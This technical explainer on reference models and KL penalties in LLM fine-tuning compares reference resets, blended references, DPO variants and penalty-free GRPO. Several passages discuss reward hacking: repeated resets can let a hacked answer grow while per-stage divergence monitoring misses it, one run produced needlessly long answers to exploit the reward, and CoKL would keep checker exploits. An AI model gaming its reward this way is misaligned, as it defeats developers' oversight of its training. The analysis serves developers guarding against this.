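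Long reinforcement-learning runs on checkable tasks also use hard updates, usually called resets. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports, in its account of a method called ProRL, that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the same remedy, which is to periodically copy a recent version of the policy into the reference and restart the optimiser.

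Suppose training reaches the penalised optimum before each reset. Every stage then multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ once more, so after $k$ stages

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(k\,r(x,y)/\beta)$$

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/k against the original reference. After four stages at β = 1, the toy policy reaches the optimum for β = 0.25 and answers C 95% of the time. No stage ends more than 0.30 nats from its own reference, yet the final policy is 2.02 nats from the original. If C is a hack, the developer cannot detect it by monitoring the divergence within each stage.

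Resetting the reference also removes the cap on how common a rare behaviour can become, because a moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it changes in total. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can show a one-in-a-million behaviour in at most about 10% of answers. If the developer then resets the reference and allows another nat, the maximum rises to about 68%, and after a second reset it is 100%.

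Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets in RLHF do more than weaken the penalty. They kept the original reference and divided β by the number of the current stage, which gives the same optimum as resetting. The falling β beat a fixed one, but resets did better still. They attribute this to the penalty keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage. However, if every stage had converged, the penalised rewards under resets and under the falling β would differ only by a constant factor and a constant for each prompt, so the updates would point in the same direction. The advantage therefore probably comes from stages that stop early, after which the new reference is the policy that training actually reached. The size of the updates may also matter.

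*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues for resetting the reference because this preserves coverage, roughly the probability that a policy keeps on the good answers its base model could already give. With a fixed reference, β has to be small for the policy to improve much, and a small β does little to keep its answers varied. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions that the reference model gives equally often. A policy that always gives the same one loses only β log 2 in penalised reward compared with a policy that uses both equally, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Resetting the reference between stages of training allows a larger β in each stage. The paper proves that resets preserve coverage and lead to the optimum if training solves each stage accurately enough. The optimum is the best policy for the measured reward, so the proof doesn't guarantee a good policy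 when that reward is wrong.

### Keeping some weight on the starting model

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalise divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ and from the current policy $\pi_t$, the version that wrote the latest batch of answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)] - \beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\big)$$

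Collecting the logarithms turns this into a single penalty against a blend of the two models that is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The reference is frozen at α = 1 and resets with every batch at α = 0.

With α between 0 and 1, the blend can follow the policy only a limited distance from the starting model. If each update reached its optimum, the log ratio between the policy and the starting model would become (1 − α) times its previous value plus $r/\beta$, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt. Repeated updates would bring the log ratio towards $r/(\alpha\beta)$, the optimum for a fixed penalty of weight αβ. With β = 1 and α = 0.25, the toy policy would reach the β = 1 optimum after one update, then approach the β = 0.25 optimum without passing it. The code rescales the advantages in each batch, so real training may not settle exactly there, but the blend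 still pulls the policy towards the starting model.

In a test on helpful dialogue, PPO beat the starting model in 81% of comparisons. With both penalties it won 88%, and with clipping as well, 90%. He and colleagues also built DAR, which uses weighted supervised learning on the policy's own answers, much like Direct Advantage Regression. Across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR's average win rate was 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of that gap came from summarisation (98% against 83%), and there was almost none on harmlessness. Another comparison plots reward against KL divergence, but it measures DAR's divergence from the blend. Because the blend follows the policy, this understates how far DAR moved from the starting model.

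As He and colleagues lowered α, performance improved and answers grew longer. At α = 0, the policy hacked the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which lacked the token that marks the end. This is fairly direct evidence for keeping some weight on a frozen model when another model supplies the reward.

### Generation uses only the policy

A fine-tuned model generates answers from its own probabilities, without the reference model. DPO, however, trains the log ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's, so a preferred answer can have the higher log ratio and still be less likely than the rejected one. Liu and colleagues measured both orderings, by log ratio and by probability, for a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback. They also reported length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4.

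| β | Win rate (%) | Preferred answer has the higher log ratio (%) | Preferred answer is more likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4 | 51.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

The best β was about 0.01, a tenth of the value earlier projects had used. Halving it made the model worse, and a second model, Tulu-2-7B, degenerated at 0.005.

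*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that the two orderings agree in only about half of pairs after DPO. In the paper's own run, the preferred answer was the more likely one in 55.9% of pairs. The paper traces the problem to pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected answer. For example, the reference might make the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one ($\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$), and training might reduce this to 2.7 times ($\Delta_\theta = -1$). At β = 1, DPO's margin is then already 2, so the update factor is only 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected answer. Without the reference, the factor would be 0.73.

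HyPO replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. A better reference would not remove the need for this, since even a model trained with SimPO gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. HyPO relies on the labels being right. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly gives the rejected answer a higher probability, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

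The mismatch may not be a fault, because generation quality depends on the total probability of good answers, and comparing two particular answers measures that poorly. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 1% of the time and divides the other 99% equally among a million good answers. Each good answer is then about 10,000 times less likely than "I don't know", so the model orders every such pair wrongly, yet 99% of its answers are good. The table also supports this, because the lowest β gave the best ordering of probabilities but a worse model.

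### Preference training without a reference

SimPO removes the reference from the DPO loss. It scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a fixed target margin. ORPO also removes the reference, and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of preferred answers.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO's basic form by repeating the DPO derivation with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. This is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, and the resulting reward is the policy's own log-probability plus a constant. SimPO's division by length and target margin don't follow from the derivation. Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions, and consider dividing by length necessary because raw log-probabilities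 would give the policy an incentive to exploit length.

Yuan and colleagues compared several methods trained on UltraFeedback. "Base" models had received only a first round of supervised fine-tuning, while "instruct" models were the developers' finished versions. The figures are again length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO, updated reference | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
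| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Updating the reference and removing it both beat ordinary DPO in every row, and neither was clearly better. HyPO's figures include the effects of an extra fixed margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO. On the Llama models, replacing negative values of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ accounted for slightly more than half of HyPO's average lead over DPO.

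Jang and colleagues ran a similar comparison. The last column is the version of IRPO that adjusts for length.

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | IRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 25.4 | 24.2 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 39.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct, second dataset | 46.6 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 52.3 |

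SimPO still beats DPO, but ORPO never does, so removing the reference isn't an improvement in itself. SimPO also had more chances to do well, because it was tried with 18 combinations of settings and DPO with only three. That search took 27 hours on 16 processors, compared with 6 hours for DPO and 11 for IRPO. Scores also vary a great deal between research teams. DPO on the Mistral base model scored 15.1% here and 22.6% in the other table, a larger difference than most of those between methods.

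Liu and colleagues are more favourable to the reference. When they removed it from the DPO loss and changed nothing else, the model did no better than DPO at its best β. At that β, DPO beat ORPO too. Some of the reported gains from reference-free training may therefore come from comparisons with a badly tuned DPO. This can't explain all of them, because the two later teams also tried DPO at β = 0.01, the best value for Mistral.

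Jang and colleagues tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether a reference protects abilities that the preference data don't cover, and found little sign of it in mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1% to 51.2% with DPO, which uses a reference, and to 56.6% with SimPO, which doesn't. The reference may have helped on a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 62.4% to 58.1% with DPO and to 54.6% with SimPO. DPO's loss covers only answers in the preference data, so the reference has no direct effect on how the policy answers a mathematics problem.

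### When the policy writes its own training data

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, nearly all of them fluent. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus can also replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes its own answers. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, adding a length-adjusted entropy bonus to a reward model's score.

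At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which worked well with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimised whatever the size of the bonus. At $10^{-7}$, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but the 1B model did about as well with no bonus at all. The 2.8B model over-optimised in every run, even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and never beat the supervised model it started from.

The KL penalty and an entropy bonus have opposite effects on the reward for unlikely text. Suppose the reference model gives a meaningless string a probability of $10^{-12}$, and training raises it to $10^{-6}$. The KL penalty subtracts 13.8β from the string's reward because the string has become a million times more likely. An entropy bonus adds 13.8β, before any adjustment for length, because the string's probability is still low, so only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards ordinary text.

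Clipping did not make up for this, even when Çağatan and Akgün narrowed the permitted change in the probability ratio to 0.0001 for the 2.8B model. The policy still took larger and larger steps and over-optimised. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that it rewarded low entropy, stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate but not the 2.8B model. Each setting had a single run on one task, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model is hard to interpret. The contrast with the KL penalty is more convincing because it appeared at all three sizes.

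### Reasoning without a KL penalty

Developers have moved furthest from using a reference model when a checker supplies the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty in its objective. It still clips against the old policy, and it uses only questions for which the policy's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, also omits the KL penalty.

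Drift is less of a concern here, because a checker that compares final answers is just as accurate when the reasoning looks unfamiliar. But at the exact optimum, a small penalty would reduce accuracy only slightly. With β = 0.04 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The optimal model would almost always solve even a problem that the reference model solves once in a million tries.

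The cost arises during training. In GRPO with its usual penalty, leaving aside clipping and the correction for the old policy, the update pushes a sampled token's log-probability by

$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right)$$

When every answer in a group is correct, the advantage $A$ is zero and only the penalty affects the update. If training has made a token 100 times less likely than under the reference, and the policy samples it, the penalty term at β = 0.04 is about 4, larger than most advantages. For a token that has become more likely, the term is never below −0.04. The penalty therefore pushes hardest to restore tokens that training has made less likely, which may be why it comes to dominate long runs.

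Direct comparisons of penalty weights give only modest support for dropping the penalty. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that lowering β from 0.04 to 0.001 raised scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points on three groups of tasks and lowered them by 0.6 points on a fourth. The run with the stronger penalty was also less stable, producing long and often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps. Answers can also grow too long for other reasons. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces increasingly long wrong answers to a bias in GRPO's objective and proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO.

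The penalty is mainly worth keeping in prolonged training. *Scaling Up RL* keeps it, along with resets of the reference model, to keep the policy's answers varied and to avoid overfitting to misleading rewards.

Another possibility is to penalise only the loss of correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a penalty called CoKL. It discards the wrong answers from both models, rescales what remains so that the probabilities sum to 1, and measures

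$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi^{+})$$

where the plus signs mark the distributions over correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts B and C in the toy case and rejects A. The reference model's correct answers are 75% B and 25% C. A policy that answers B 75% of the time, C 25% and never A has a CoKL of zero, although its ordinary divergence from the reference is 0.92. If it shifts to 95% B and 5% C, its accuracy is still perfect but CoKL rises to 0.23, and it grows without limit as C disappears. The policy can thus become more accurate at no cost, but is penalised for abandoning a method that worked. CoKL needs a reference model that sometimes solves the problem, and it would equally preserve any exploit that the checker accepts.

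### Matching the reference to the reward

How much a developer needs a frozen reference depends mainly on whether the reward stays accurate as the policy changes. A learned reward model or a language-model judge becomes less reliable on unfamiliar answers, so the reference should still include the starting model, either alone or in a blend like the one He and colleagues use. Resetting the reference is riskier with such a reward, and a developer who does so should track divergence from the original model and check quality with a separate judge.

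With a fixed set of preference pairs, the reference is optional. Tuning β or the target margin matters at least as much as the choice of reference, and so does testing abilities that the pairs don't cover. When the reward comes from a sound checker, the simplest choice is to train without a penalty, then add one with periodic resets of the reference if a long run stalls or its answers become too alike. If the checker has a flaw that the starting model almost never exploits, a penalty against that frozen model is still useful, because a reset could make the exploit part of the new reference.
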